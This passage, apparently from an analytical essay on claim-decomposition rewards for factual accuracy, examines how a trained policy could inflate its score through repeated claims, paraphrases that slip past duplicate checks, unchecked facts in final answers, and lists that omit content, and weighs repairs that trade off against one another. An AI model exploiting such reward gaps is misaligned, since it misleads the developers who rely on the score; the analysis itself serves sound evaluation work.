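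Repeated claims can easily get into a list, as an example in the paper's own prompts shows. In a list about electric-car batteries, claim 7 gives most lithium-ion batteries a lifespan of around 300–500 charge cycles, and claim 9 gives the same figure for lithium-ion batteries in general. The example labels both as correct, so together they would add 0.8 to the reward instead of 0.4. The prompt that produced the first training examples also asks for 20 or more claims, and the researchers kept the longest well-formatted response to each question.

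One fix would be to treat every repeated claim as unsupported. Each repeat would then lower the reward by 0.6 instead of raising it by 0.4, though the policy could still gain reward from paraphrases that the duplicate check missed.

The paper reports large gains in accuracy. On biographies, 65.9% of the model's claims were supported, compared with 47.1% for the method of Chen and colleagues. But the model wrote its own list of claims, which went straight to the verifier, while VeriScore's decomposer extracted the claims from the other method's answers. Any repeated or easy claims on the model's list would count towards its accuracy. The researchers also measured how many facts from a reference set the answers covered, which repetition can't improve, and report that coverage stayed competitive with the untrained model's.

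Most of the gain in accuracy on biographies came before the model was rewarded for supported claims. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 64.7% when the researchers trained the model's confidence scores, then only to 65.9% in the final stage, which used this reward. They did not count repeated claims before and after the final stage, so we don't know whether the model learned to repeat itself.

The final answer is another weak point because the matching check compares the claim list with the reasoning, not with the answer that the reader sees. The answer-writing prompt forbids new facts, but adding them would not change the accuracy score. A developer could run an ordinary decomposer on the final answer and look for claims that aren't on the policy's list, but that would bring back the errors that the design was meant to avoid.

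### Repairs that work against each other

Each kind of decomposition error has a natural repair, but most repairs make some other error more likely.

| Error | Repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Compare the list with the answer and add what is missing | More opinions and trivial claims on the list |
| Merge | Split compound claims | Lost names, dates and connections |
| Split into trivial parts | Remove trivial claims or give them less weight | An answer that consists of a basic fact gets no credit |
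| Duplication | Keep one of several claims that entail one another | A repeated falsehood counts only once |
| Rewording that loses context | Write the missing details into the claim | Longer claims with several parts, and more overlap between claims |

*CREDENCE* gives examples of these conflicts. In one, a correct list had separate claims that a vaccine was tested on 3,200 volunteers and that it reduced symptoms by 35%. When the language model revised the list, it rejoined them as "The vaccine, which was tested on 3,200 volunteers, reduced symptoms by 35%". About 4% of these revisions on the social media examples increased the share of compound claims.

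Splitting a sentence into claims can lose information needed to check it. For example, suppose a response states that a website went offline because a database crashed at 09:18. Splitting this gives one claim about the crash and one about the website, but only the first includes the time. Adding the time to both would make the second claim easier to check, but would repeat a detail. Neither version includes the claim that the crash took the website offline, so an error about the cause would go unnoticed.

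Doing the repairs in the right order can limit errors. Splitting should come before restoring context, because splitting removes names and dates. Removing duplicates should come after both, since added context can make claims overlap. A final comparison with the answer can then catch anything the earlier steps lost.

Repairing a list that is already good can also make it worse. *CREDENCE* found that forced splitting broke up valid claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest decomposer it tested, so its system skips repairs when a list passes every check. Skipping them is sensible for ordinary text but risky in a reward. The list that omits Halvik's memoir passes every check, so the system would not repair it, and a policy could learn to write more sentences that produce such lists.
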